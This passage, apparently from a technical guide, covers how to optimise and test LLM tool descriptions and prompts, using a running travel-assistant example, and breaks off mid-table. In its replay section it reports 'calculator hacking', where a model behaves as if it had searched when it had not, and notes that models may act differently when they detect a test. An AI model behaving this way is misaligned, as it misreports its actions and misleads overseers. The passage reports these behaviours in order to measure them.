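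The result is weaker evidence about rewriting than it seems, because for seven of the nine skills the first draft already scored at least 90% on the training queries and the loop stopped without rewriting anything. For these skills, the first and last columns both show unrevised drafts, and the differences between them (up to 1.2 points) are probably chance. The test is also not very sensitive, because eight good descriptions remained in place each time. Even the first drafts averaged only one point below the manual versions. Zhou and colleagues don't report a test with all nine automatic descriptions together.

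The clearest benefit was speed. An applied scientist took 120 minutes to tune the description of one skill by hand, and the program took 3.8 minutes to produce a comparable one. That is 32 times as fast, but the comparison covers only one skill and one person. The program also needs labelled training queries, which somebody has to prepare or check.

### One rewrite or many?

Zhou and colleagues then tested which parts of the procedure matter, using ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools from real web services. Many have terse descriptions, such as "Search Book by its name", so there is more to improve than in a tuned product. For each request, a search program picked 20 candidate tools and the model chose among them. These are the gains over the original descriptions, averaged over about 48 tools:

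| Procedure | Gain in F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One rewrite, with all the errors | 4.45 |
| Up to 5 rounds | 4.24 |
| Up to 10 rounds | 4.65 |
| Up to 30 rounds | 5.07 |

A single rewrite achieved almost 90% of the gain from 30 rounds of rewriting. Showing the language model only false positives or only false negatives changed the gain by about 0.1 points. Also rewriting the description of the closest competing tool made no visible difference, probably because a clear boundary in one description is enough to separate the two tools.

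Yang and Shi, by contrast, found that repeated revision greatly improved system prompts, probably because their optimiser had to collect many hidden rules from four failures at a time. A tool description mainly has to define one boundary, and the single rewrite uses all the known errors. For the travel company, one rewrite of refund_booking based on all forty lost tickets would be a sensible first attempt.

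### A short list or a large catalogue

The gains were much smaller when the model chose from a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools. On the main group of ToolBench requests, F1 started at about 91%, and rewriting the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The language model's unrevised drafts lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points with a fixed list, but raised it by 1.5 to 2.1 points when a search program chose the candidate tools.

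When a search program picks candidates from thousands of tools, a tool's description must help the program find the tool and then help the task model choose it over the other candidates. A fuller description helps with the search because it gives the program more words to match. When the list of tools is short, the description only has to help the model choose, and a fuller one can blur a distinction that the original made clearly.

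Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers should optimise tool descriptions in the setting where they will use them. When a search program chose the candidate tools, descriptions tuned in that setting gained 3.7 to 4.5 points, while descriptions tuned on fixed lists gained only 0.4 to 1.0. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the lower figures are averages over all 100 tools and the higher ones cover only the 43 to 48 tools with errors to learn from. If the other tools gained nothing, the best result would be about 2.2 points over all 100.

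Letting the model search for tools can help even without better descriptions. Anthropic gives an example in which 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) before the conversation starts. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic considers search less useful for applications with fewer than ten tools, such as the travel assistant.

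*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that uses traces to predict which tools an agent is likely to need next, based on the order of earlier calls. The system showed GPT-5.4 only five of 128 tools at each step, which improved tool choice by 4.7 points. When GPT-5.4 carried out whole tasks on its own, it completed about as many as with the full list, but used 61% fewer input tokens per step. Better tool choice therefore doesn't guarantee that more customers get what they need, and the travel company should also measure completed bookings.

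### When wording cannot separate two tools

Sometimes two tools are meant to do the same thing. Suppose the travel company adds a tool called fix_disruption for customers whose flights the airline has moved. A customer whose flight now leaves three hours later asks to fly the next day instead. Either fix_disruption or change_booking could handle this request. If the company's staff can't agree on which tool is right, no description can make the choice correct.

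Zhou and colleagues propose diagnosing such cases by looking for a tool whose F1 starts low, rises sharply on the training queries and barely moves on separate validation queries. An optimiser can always fit a description to the quirks of its training queries, but this won't help with new queries if the tools truly overlap. If fix_disruption's F1 rose from 60% to 90% in training but only from 60% to 62% in validation, the company should consider merging the tools or writing a firm rule for choosing between them.

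The evidence for this diagnostic is weak. It comes from two of the nine skills, internal knowledge and work-back plan, which gained 31 and 28 points in training. Zhou and colleagues write that neither improved on the manual descriptions in the final test, but both scored slightly higher in their results (81.0% and 79.7% against 79.4%). The training and final scores also aren't directly comparable, because training F1 covers one skill and final F1 covers the whole assistant. The evidence of a problem with internal knowledge is somewhat stronger. In all three runs, the assistant scored two to four points lower with the skill on than off, although the two scores used different sets of test queries.

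A gap can also come from having too few examples. The skills had between 10 and 119 positive training queries each, and the paper's appendix attributes the gap to this shortage. On ToolBench, large training gains usually carried over to new queries, and only two of 48 tools showed the warning sign. Tools that started below 65% gained 6.3 points on validation queries, compared with 0.6 for the others, so a low starting score alone is a good reason to rewrite a description. To find the cause of a gap, a developer could have two people label the disputed queries independently. If they disagree about the right tool, the scopes overlap, but if they agree, more training examples may be enough.

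### Learning to rewrite without traces

Other methods learn from calling the tools. DRAFT (2025) collects traces of a tool in use and has a language model revise the documentation over several rounds. Play2Prompt (2025) works from traces of single calls. DOCSCHISEL (2026) bases its rewrites on failed traces and uses successful ones to check that the edits haven't broken anything. These methods need new traces for every new tool, and collecting them may be impractical or unsafe. For example, the travel company couldn't safely test refund_booking on real tickets.

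Guo and colleagues, who work at the software company Intuit, trained a model to write descriptions from a tool's name, parameters and existing description. Their method, Trace-Free+, changes the weights of this description writer, a small model called Qwen3-4B. The task model can stay as it is. The method needs traces for training, but not for the tools it later describes:

1. A language model rewrites the descriptions of 991 training tools according to general guidelines, which started from Anthropic's public advice.
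2. An agent attempts requests that need several tools. A program called RIMRULE (2025) compares its failures with the correct calls and derives rules, for example on which formats a parameter accepts. The language model adds the relevant rules to each description.
3. The description writer learns to reproduce these improved descriptions. In the first stage of training, 90% of the examples include a summary of the traces. In the second stage, only 10% do, so the writer has to infer the likely restrictions from the other information.

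The table gives the percentage of requests for which GPT-4.1 chose and successfully called the right tool at every step. None of the test tools appeared in training.

| Descriptions | StableToolBench, several steps | StableToolBench, one step | Film database | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5 | 59.2 | 49.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten by guidelines only | 41.5 | 61.6 | 58.0 | 45.7 |
| Writer trained without traces | 44.1 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 44.7 |
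| Trace-Free+ | 44.6 | 60.7 | 74.9 | 49.3 |

Trace-Free+ came first in three columns, but the guidelines alone brought most of the improvement in two of these and did best on one-step requests. The guidelines are also much easier to apply, so a developer with a few tools should probably start with them. The scores somewhat overstate live performance, because the test program supplied the correct tool's result after a wrong choice, which made later steps easier. The main comparison also leaves out DRAFT and Play2Prompt, so it doesn't show whether a trained writer can match a method that has called the tool.

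Better descriptions helped most when there were many tools. With up to 150 extra tools on the list, Trace-Free+ descriptions led to 61% more completed multi-step requests on average, in relative terms, than the original descriptions. On another benchmark with short tool lists, the gains were at most 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Guo and colleagues also compared rewriting the descriptions with fine-tuning a small agent on other tools. On the film and Spotify requests, the agent's success rate was 54.1% with the original descriptions. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 55.0%, new descriptions alone to 62.1%, and both together to 62.9%. On StableToolBench, whose tools resemble the training tools, fine-tuning and new descriptions helped about equally.

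A model that describes a tool without having called it may invent restrictions. The original documentation for a tool that rates how walkable an address is asks for a "URL encoded address", but the Trace-Free+ description says that the address must not be URL-encoded. Guo and colleagues present this as a correction, and it may be one, but the model had no trace to check it against. They acknowledge that the model sometimes makes up limits and that they can't easily measure how often. If it wrote that change_booking works only within 30 days of departure, the assistant would turn away customers with later departures without producing a tool error. Somebody who knows the software should check every new restriction.

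### Anthropic's advice on writing tools

Anthropic recommends describing a tool as if to a new colleague, including the background that its designers take for granted. For the travel company, the description should say that a refund cancels the whole ticket. Parameter names should be unambiguous, for example "user_id" instead of "user". Starting tool names with the service name, as in "asana_search" and "jira_search", helps to distinguish services. In Anthropic's tests, whether the service name came before or after the action made a noticeable difference that varied between models, so developers should test both.

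The pattern of errors can suggest how to fix a tool. Many calls with invalid parameters may point to an unclear description or a lack of examples, while many redundant calls may mean the tool returns too little at a time. Sample calls in the tool definition can show what a list of parameters can't, such as the date format or which optional fields belong together. In Anthropic's internal tests, such examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%.

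Anthropic also recommends having fewer tools. One tool that finds a free slot and books a meeting can replace separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, has about 20 tools, and the team is reluctant to add more because each gives the model another option to consider.

In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an agent tried a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* presents a program that suggests edits to skill descriptions to reduce false positives and false negatives. The edits made the model call the right skill more reliably for five of six public skills. These results are weaker evidence than the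 controlled comparisons by Zhou, Guo and their colleagues, because Anthropic sells the models and features involved and publishes neither the number of test cases nor the variation between runs.

### Why one edit requires a full retest

The model compares tool descriptions, so editing one can change how often the model calls the other tools. Suppose the travel company tries to reduce unwanted refunds by changing the description of change_booking to "Use for any request about an existing booking", then repeats the test with the same 150 requests.

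| The customer needs | Model calls change_booking | Model calls refund_booking |
|---|---|---|
| A change (100 requests) | 98 | 2 |
| A refund (50 requests) | 25 | 25 |

The F1 of change_booking rises from 84% to 88%, and the total number of correct choices rises from 120 to 123. But the F1 of refund_booking, whose description hasn't changed, falls from 73% to 65%, and half of the customers who need a refund no longer get one. Neither a test of the edited tool alone nor the overall accuracy would reveal this. The company needs separate results for each tool, from a test that includes requests for every tool and some requests that need no tool.

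In one run of Microsoft's study, which used at most 20 positive and 20 negative training queries per skill, the whole assistant's F1 was 66.7% with a new description for the manager-lookup skill, compared with 79.7% in the main run. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to random variation in the system, but the skill's results differed by at most 1.6 points across their three repeat runs. Whatever the cause, a developer who saw such a drop should repeat the test before releasing the description.

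The company needs to run the same test when it adds or removes a tool, or switches to a new task model. Testing is harder for a provider whose tools serve many different agents, which is the situation Ravichandran and colleagues designed their optimiser for. An edit reaches every agent that uses the tool, and each agent may combine it with different other tools. A description that works alongside change_booking in one company's assistant may lead another company's assistant to call the provider's tool when it should call one the provider has never seen.

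## How can a new prompt be tested on past conversations?

Old messages are enough to test tool choice, but customers' reactions are harder to test because the log only contains reactions to the old prompt's answers. For example, the Lisbon customer gave a thumbs-up to a message about a refund. If the assistant moves her to the Thursday flight instead under a new prompt, that thumbs-up is not evidence about the new answer.

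A replay runs a new prompt on the inputs of a recorded conversation. In a long conversation, the customer's recorded replies may not fit what the assistant says under the new prompt. Suppose a customer writes that he can't fly on Tuesday, the old assistant lists three flights on Thursday, and he replies "the second one". If the new prompt makes the assistant first ask whether he would like a change or a refund, the same reply reads as a request for a refund. The replay therefore has to stop early or use made-up customer replies.

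### Replaying a single turn

In the simplest replay, the developer cuts off a recorded conversation after one of the customer's messages and has the task model write only the next answer under the new prompt.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well replaying past conversations predicts live behaviour. They replayed ChatGPT conversations with models that were about to be released, and an LLM judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. They then compared the rate of each kind with its rate in real traffic after each release. They changed the model, not the prompt, but a developer can test a prompt in the same way.

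OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least that factor and both methods could make a forecast, replay got the direction of the change right 12 times, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got it right 7 times.

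The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories and had no clear advantage overall. It did better where rates had changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories. Because many prompt edits have small effects, a developer should replay the old and new prompts in the same setup and compare the results, rather than compare a replay with live figures.

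The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This should have reproduced the live rates but did not, and they suspect this was mainly because the test software differed from the live system. Without such mismatches, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

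The travel company can do the same check by replaying its current prompt before it tests a new one. If the model requests far fewer unwanted refunds in the replay than in the log, the test setup differs from the live system. The check needs a random sample of conversations rather than the forty lost tickets. The model's answers vary, so some of those forty conversations would go right the second time even if nothing had changed.

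Replayed conversations are also hard to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the traditional test cases.

Testing a single turn can show whether the model calls refund_booking when a customer wants a new date, but not whether the customer ends up with a ticket if the new prompt has the assistant ask a question first. A replay from the fourth message also keeps the earlier answers given under the old prompt, so it tests the new prompt on a conversation that might have gone differently if the new prompt had been used from the start. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but they were estimating rates of misbehaviour, so their result may not apply to bookings,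 which usually take several turns to complete.

### Running the tools again

The search in the Lisbon trace returned a Thursday flight at £170. If the company repeats that search a month later, the flight will have left. The test program can return the recorded result when the new prompt leads to exactly the same call, but it has no recorded result for a call to change_booking.

The most reliable solution is a sandbox, a copy of the booking system restored to its state at the start of the conversation. The model can then change bookings without affecting real customers, and the company can check at the end whether the customer has a seat. This is easy in a benchmark with a small invented database. A real company has to save a snapshot from the start of the conversation, and some of the information, such as another airline's free seats, may be in systems it doesn't control.

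A language model can also simulate the tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the second model wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network services.

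Both the simulator and the second model were based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The simulator can also return results that are plausible but false. For example, it could report a free seat on a full flight, and the new prompt would then get credit for an impossible booking.

### Simulated customers

If a test continues past the new prompt's first answer, someone has to write the customer's next message. In benchmarks, a language model usually writes it, following instructions about what the customer wants. Researchers have recently compared these simulated users with real people.

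The largest comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. The assistant, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

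The simulated customers were easier to serve than human ones. They gave more details at the start, including order numbers, and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
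| Trying another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored how closely simulated customers resembled people, combining behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Four models trained to imitate people also scored below people, and the assistant completed fewer tasks with these models than with people, probably because the models followed the role instructions poorly.

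*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator also affects the score. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the success rate on retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

They also had people from four countries attempt 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The assistant's success rate averaged 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with American participants, but the rates at each level differed by 15.1 points on average. The assistant succeeded with only 39.0% of people on tasks that it had completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, and with 30.8% of people on tasks that it had never completed in simulation. Part of this second gap may be an artefact of how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked ones where all five simulated attempts had failed,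 and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

The gap was wider for some customers than for others. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was off by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A prompt chosen with simulated customers could serve some real customers much worse than the test suggests.

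These errors can raise some prompts' scores more than others, which can change which prompt comes first. Suppose one prompt helps customers who have lost their booking number and another is slightly quicker for those who have it. If every simulated customer supplies the number in the first message, the second prompt will score higher, even if half of the real customers have to look for theirs.

### Giving the simulator a profile

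Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) got better results in *SimulatorArena* by basing each simulated user on a real one. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine language models on mathematics problems or on documents such as emails. From each conversation, GPT-4o extracted a profile of the user's knowledge, preferences and style, such as message length and how the user gave feedback. A simulator then played that user in a conversation with the same assistant.

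To test the simulators, the researchers grouped conversations by assistant and type of task, and measured how well ratings of the simulated conversations matched the order of people's ratings. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the best profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 on mathematics tasks and from 0.55 to 0.70 on document tasks. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

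This suits replay because the company can extract a profile from the conversation it already has. The Lisbon customer's profile would include the moved meeting, her wish to fly on Thursday and the expected fare difference. It should leave out that a refund cancels the ticket, because she didn't know that.

Profiles have weaknesses too. They come from conversations with the old assistant, so they may include impatience or confusion that the old assistant caused. The nine models also varied in quality, so they were probably easier to rank than two wordings of one prompt. General instructions to behave like a real person may not help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their findings, and its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

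Real customers can react differently to the same situation. In a study by Dou and colleagues, pairs of participants who worked on the same document topic with the same model rated the interaction differently in 78.5% of cases. A single simulated reaction is therefore only one of many possible reactions, so the company should run each case several times.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing versions broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The travel company could use simulated customers to reject prompts that fail badly, then have its staff play customers to test the last two or three candidates.

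### Judging the new outcome

The result of the replay still has to be judged. An LLM can do this, but it may disagree with the customer. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5.1's scores for how human the assistant seemed were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale, but GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task was complete. The next section explains how to validate a judge.

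The participants' judgements also differed from the results of a database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be partly successful at best. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the check, which they say is too strict and misses what people care about, and other researchers have found faults in this version of τ-bench. But the participants couldn't see the database, so some may have made the Lisbon customer's mistake and believed an assistant that told them everything was in order.

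Another option is to train a model on the log to predict users' reactions, then use it to score the new answers. WildReward, described earlier, is such a model. Meta has built another, discussed in a later section, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with live results. However, a model trained this way learns from reactions to the old prompt's answers. If customers liked the old assistant's cheerful confirmations, the model may give a high score to a cheerful confirmation of the wrong booking.

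### Weighting real reactions

Off-policy evaluation is a statistical method that doesn't need simulated customers. It uses records collected under one way of choosing prompts to estimate how another would perform. It works if the company has assigned prompts to customers at random and knows the probability of each assignment.

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, set out the problem for prompts. Let

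- x be the context, meaning what the application knows about the user and the request before it chooses a prompt;
- a be the prompt it chooses;
- s be the text the task model then generates;
- r be the reward, for example 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise.

A prompt policy, π, is a rule for choosing prompts, and π(a | x) is the probability that it chooses prompt a in context x. "Always use prompt B" is a policy with π(B | x) = 1 for every x. The value of a policy is the average reward if the company used it for everybody:

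V(π) = E[r], where x ~ p(x), a ~ π(a | x), s ~ p_LLM(s | x, a) and r ~ p(r | x, s)

E means the average and ~ means "drawn from". The four distributions describe, in order, which requests arrive, which prompt the policy chooses, what the task model writes and how the user reacts. A new policy changes only the second distribution.

The logging policy, π₀, is the one in use when the company collected the data. The log contains n records, and record i consists of xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ and rᵢ. Inverse propensity weighting estimates the value of a new policy as follows:

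V_IPW(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Σᵢ means the sum over all records. The weight wᵢ compensates for how rarely the logging policy chose a prompt. If a prompt had a 10% chance of being chosen, each record of it counts as ten conversations.

Suppose the company recorded 10,000 conversations and assigned prompt B at random to 10% of them and prompt A to the rest. Of the 1,000 conversations with B, 120 received a thumbs-up (an unusually high rate, chosen to keep the numbers round). For the policy "always use B", the weight is 1 / 0.1 = 10 for every conversation with B and 0 for every conversation with A. The estimated thumbs-up rate is 120 × 10 / 10,000 = 12%.

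This is also the plain average for B, as in an ordinary A/B test, because every conversation had the same chance of getting B. Weighting becomes useful when the chances differ. Suppose the company was cautious about refunds and assigned B to only 2% of refund requests but to 18% of date changes.

| Request | Prompt | Probability in the log | Conversations | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-up ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
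| Refund | A | 0.98 | 4,900 | 294 | 300 |
| Refund | B | 0.02 | 100 | 4 | 200 |
| Date change | A | 0.82 | 4,100 | 656 | 800 |
| Date change | B | 0.18 | 900 | 180 | 1,000 |

B's plain average is 18.4% (184 out of 1,000), compared with 10.6% for A. But B handled mostly date changes, which please customers more under either prompt. The weighted estimates are (200 + 1,000) / 10,000 = 12% for always using B and (300 + 800) / 10,000 = 11% for always using A, so weighting reduces B's lead from 7.8 percentage points to 1.

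The same log can also be used to test a policy that nobody has used. If the company used A for refunds and B for date changes, the estimate would be (300 + 1,000) / 10,000 = 13%. The two averages from an A/B test wouldn't be enough to calculate this.

The company assigns the prompt once for the whole conversation, so each customer's later messages are real responses to that prompt and the company doesn't have to guess them. Instead of a click, the reward could be 1 if the bookings database shows the right ticket at the end of the day, which would avoid most of the problems with users' reactions.

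### When weighting breaks down

Rare assignments make the estimate unstable. Each thumbs-up for B on a refund has a weight of 50, so one more would raise B's estimate by half a percentage point. A common remedy is to clip the weights at a maximum, which reduces the instability but introduces some bias. Another is to self-normalise the estimate by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n. If B had happened to handle 1,040 conversations in the simple example and earned a thumbs-up in 125, the original formula would give 12.5%, while the self-normalised one would give 1,250 / 10,400 = 12.0%.

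*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies both remedies to the logs of a health coach. The study clips weights at 50, which affects at most 0.29% of them, and uses classifiers to estimate the logging probabilities from the data. It evaluates each turn separately and does not claim to give an unbiased estimate of the value of a whole course of coaching.

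The study also corrects for missing ratings by giving more weight to ratings from situations where users seldom leave them. This helps if the recorded context accounts for who leaves a rating. It can't correct for a prompt that invites only satisfied customers to rate, as in the earlier example.

This method cannot estimate how prompt C would perform, because the company has never shown it to anybody. Its logging probability is zero, and no record contains a reaction to it. A carelessly written program might give every record a weight of zero and wrongly report that C would earn no thumbs-up.

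### Adding a reward model

A predictor of reactions can produce a number for C. Let q(x, a) be the reward that the predictor expects in context x with prompt a. The reward-model estimate, also called the direct method, averages these predictions over the logged requests:

V_DM(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a)

The inner sum runs over the available prompts, and for "always use C" it equals q(xᵢ, C). The company could calculate this by running C on each request and having the predictor score the answer. If the predictor is wrong about C, the estimate is wrong too, however many records there are.

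The doubly robust estimate adds a correction based on real reactions:

V_DR(π) = V_DM(π) + (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢ [rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)]

The term in brackets is the predictor's error on a conversation where the reaction is known. In the simple example, suppose the predicted thumbs-up rate under B is 14% across all 10,000 conversations. For the 1,000 conversations that used B, the predicted total is 150 thumbs-ups, but there were only 120. The estimate is then 14% + 10 × (120 − 150) / 10,000 = 11%.

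This is lower than the 12% from weighting alone because the predicted rate was 15% for the conversations that had B and 14% overall. B seems to have received slightly easier requests by chance, and the doubly robust estimate corrects for that.

The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the weights or the predictor is right. If the company sets the assignment probabilities and records them, the weights are right, so a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't systematically bias it. For C, however, every weight is zero, so the correction disappears and a prediction of 16% would remain unchecked.

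Reporting 13% for C assumes that the predictor overestimates C by three points, as it does B. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) analyses this kind of correction, known as prediction-powered inference. When the old and new answers come from different distributions, the correction is unbiased only if the predictor's average error is the same for both. It would be biased if, for example, C produced much longer answers and the predictor overrated long answers.

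### Borrowing from similar answers

The log contains some information about C, because C might have produced some of the answers that customers saw. One could weight each logged answer by its probability under C divided by its probability under the old policy. This works badly for long texts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 200 tokens is 3% less likely under C, the weight is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.002. If each is 3% more likely, the weight is about 370. Many providers of closed models also don't reveal these probabilities.

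Xiang and colleagues instead compare answers by meaning. They convert the old, human-rated answers and the new, unrated ones into vectors, then weight the old answers so that, as a group, they match the new ones as closely as possible. These weights replace the probability ratios in the correction. In a simulation with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated examples, this method had the smallest average error of those they compared as the difference between the old and new distributions grew.

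Kiyohara and colleagues use a related idea to learn a prompt policy from users' reactions. Their method, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), treats a reaction to one sentence as evidence about similar sentences, whichever prompt produced them. For a logged sentence s, φ(s) is the group of sentences close to it in meaning, with closer sentences counting for more. The weight becomes

w(φ(s), x) = π(φ(s) | x) / π₀(φ(s) | x)

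where the numerator and denominator are the probabilities that the new and old policies produce something in that group. If the old policy confirmed a date change in similar words 20% of the time and the new one does so 60% of the time, the weight is 3. The new policy may use C, as long as C's answers resemble some that customers have seen.

DSO uses these weights to improve the policy step by step. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, the direction in which to change them is approximately

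∇V(π_θ) ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ w(φ(sᵢ), xᵢ) ∇log π_θ(φ(sᵢ) | xᵢ) rᵢ

where ∇ means the direction of steepest increase. In effect, the policy becomes more likely to choose prompts that produce sentences like those users rewarded. DSO chooses among existing prompts and doesn't write new ones.

The developer has to decide how similar two sentences must be to share a reaction. Broad groups keep the weights small and the estimate stable, but they can combine sentences that users would react to differently. For example, "Your ticket has been changed" and "Your ticket has been cancelled" are close in wording and probably fairly close as vectors. Narrow groups avoid this error but leave fewer reactions to learn from.

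### How well DSO works

Kiyohara and colleagues tested DSO on their own benchmark, OfflinePrompts. Its first part uses artificial vectors instead of text. With 1,000 candidate prompts, DSO learned a better policy from 500 records than the other methods did from 8,000. The other methods included weighting by prompt, a reward model and a doubly robust combination of the two.

The second part is about describing films to suit a user's taste. The prompt is a keyword such as "scifi" or "tragedy", and the language model Mistral 7B writes a one-sentence description. The policy chooses among 1,000 keywords, using 50,000 logged records. A learned policy's improvement is how much it raises the reward above that of descriptions written without a keyword. Over 25 trials, DSO's average improvement was five times that of the other methods.

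The rewards for these descriptions are simulated by DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on star ratings from the website MovieLens and on generated descriptions of the films. The users who gave those ratings never saw the descriptions. The simulated reward therefore reflects whether a description matches a user's taste in films, with no separate check for accuracy. Describing a comedy as science fiction could earn a higher reward when the simulated user is a science-fiction fan.

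The experiment supports the claim that similar sentences can make a log more informative, but it doesn't show how much real users' reactions would improve. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) also uses OfflinePrompts, with 100 prompts and simulated rewards. The travel assistant is also much more complicated than a one-sentence description. Two of its conversations may end with almost the same message even though only one customer has a ticket, so the company would have to compare tool calls and bookings as well as the text.

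### What to record in advance

A company that wants to use these methods later has to record three things while the conversations happen. The first is the exact prompt version, including the system prompt, all tool descriptions and the model's identifier. Williams and colleagues often found that misbehaviour rates changed more within a model's deployment than between one model and the next. They couldn't clearly isolate the cause, partly because the system prompts had changed during the deployments.

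*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for experts who process public comments on environmental projects. The system records every prompt, input and output, and how the outputs depended on one another. When an expert corrects a result, the system can trace the correction back to the prompts that contributed to the result. The evaluation ran without human feedback, so it doesn't show whether such corrections improve the prompts.

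The second item is the assignment probability and the information the application used to choose the prompt. The probability must be recorded as it stood when the prompt was chosen, because many systems use a prompt more often as its results improve. Estimating it afterwards, as in the health-coach study, is risky if something outside the log influenced the choice. For instance, if staff switched angry callers to prompt B by hand, B would look worse than it is.

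Recording the probability helps only if the choice of prompt is partly random. A company that always uses the prompt it thinks best will learn nothing about the others. Raab and colleagues reserve some of their choices for untried prompts. The travel company could assign a promising variant to 5% or 10% of conversations once it has passed the offline tests.

The third item is the state of the tools. For each conversation, the company needs the time, every tool call with its full result, and a way to restore the bookings and fares as they were at the start. The recorded calls alone would be enough to reproduce the Lisbon customer's refund, but testing whether a new prompt could have got her to Lisbon on Thursday also requires knowing which seats were free when she asked.

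## How can a developer tell that the winning prompt is really better?

An optimiser may score dozens of prompt variants on recorded conversations, and the developer then picks the one with the highest score. That score usually overstates how well the prompt will do on new conversations, because picking the top scorer selects for luck with the test cases as well as for quality. The size of the error depends mostly on how many cases there are and how the developer has divided them.

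### Dividing the cases

The travel company should divide its recorded conversations into three sets before the optimiser reads any of them. The second model reads failures from the writing set, often called the training set. The optimiser compares variants on the selection set, often called the validation set. At the end, the company runs the old prompt and the winner once on the held-out set. If staff have checked the right outcome for 1,000 conversations, the company might use 300 for writing, 300 for selecting and 400 for the final test. The final test needs the most conversations because the difference between the two prompts may be small.

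The data should be split even when nobody is training the model's weights. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing among prompts on some data makes the winner's score on that data too high. A second problem is that an optimiser that reads the cases can write what it learns about them into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested this on 64 questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay in court. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the optimiser hadn't seen the test questions, and to 95.3% when it had.

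A random split can still leak information between the sets, for example when one customer writes five times about the same trip. All of a customer's conversations should therefore go in the same set, and test cases that a model generated from a failed trace should go in the same set as that trace. The held-out set should contain the most recent conversations, because a prompt written in September has to work in October, when fares and routes may have changed.

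The company should put some lost tickets in each set so that it can tell whether the fix works on new examples. It should also keep one or two other failure modes entirely out of the writing and selection sets, to see how the new prompt affects problems the optimiser never read about.

If the company edits the prompt after seeing the held-out result and tests again on the same set, it is now using that set to select prompts. It then needs newer conversations for the next final test.

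### A test made only of failures

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations and fails in 400. A new prompt fixes half of the failures but breaks 3% of the conversations that used to work.

| | Conversations | Successes with the old prompt | Successes with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to fail | 400 | 0 | 200 |
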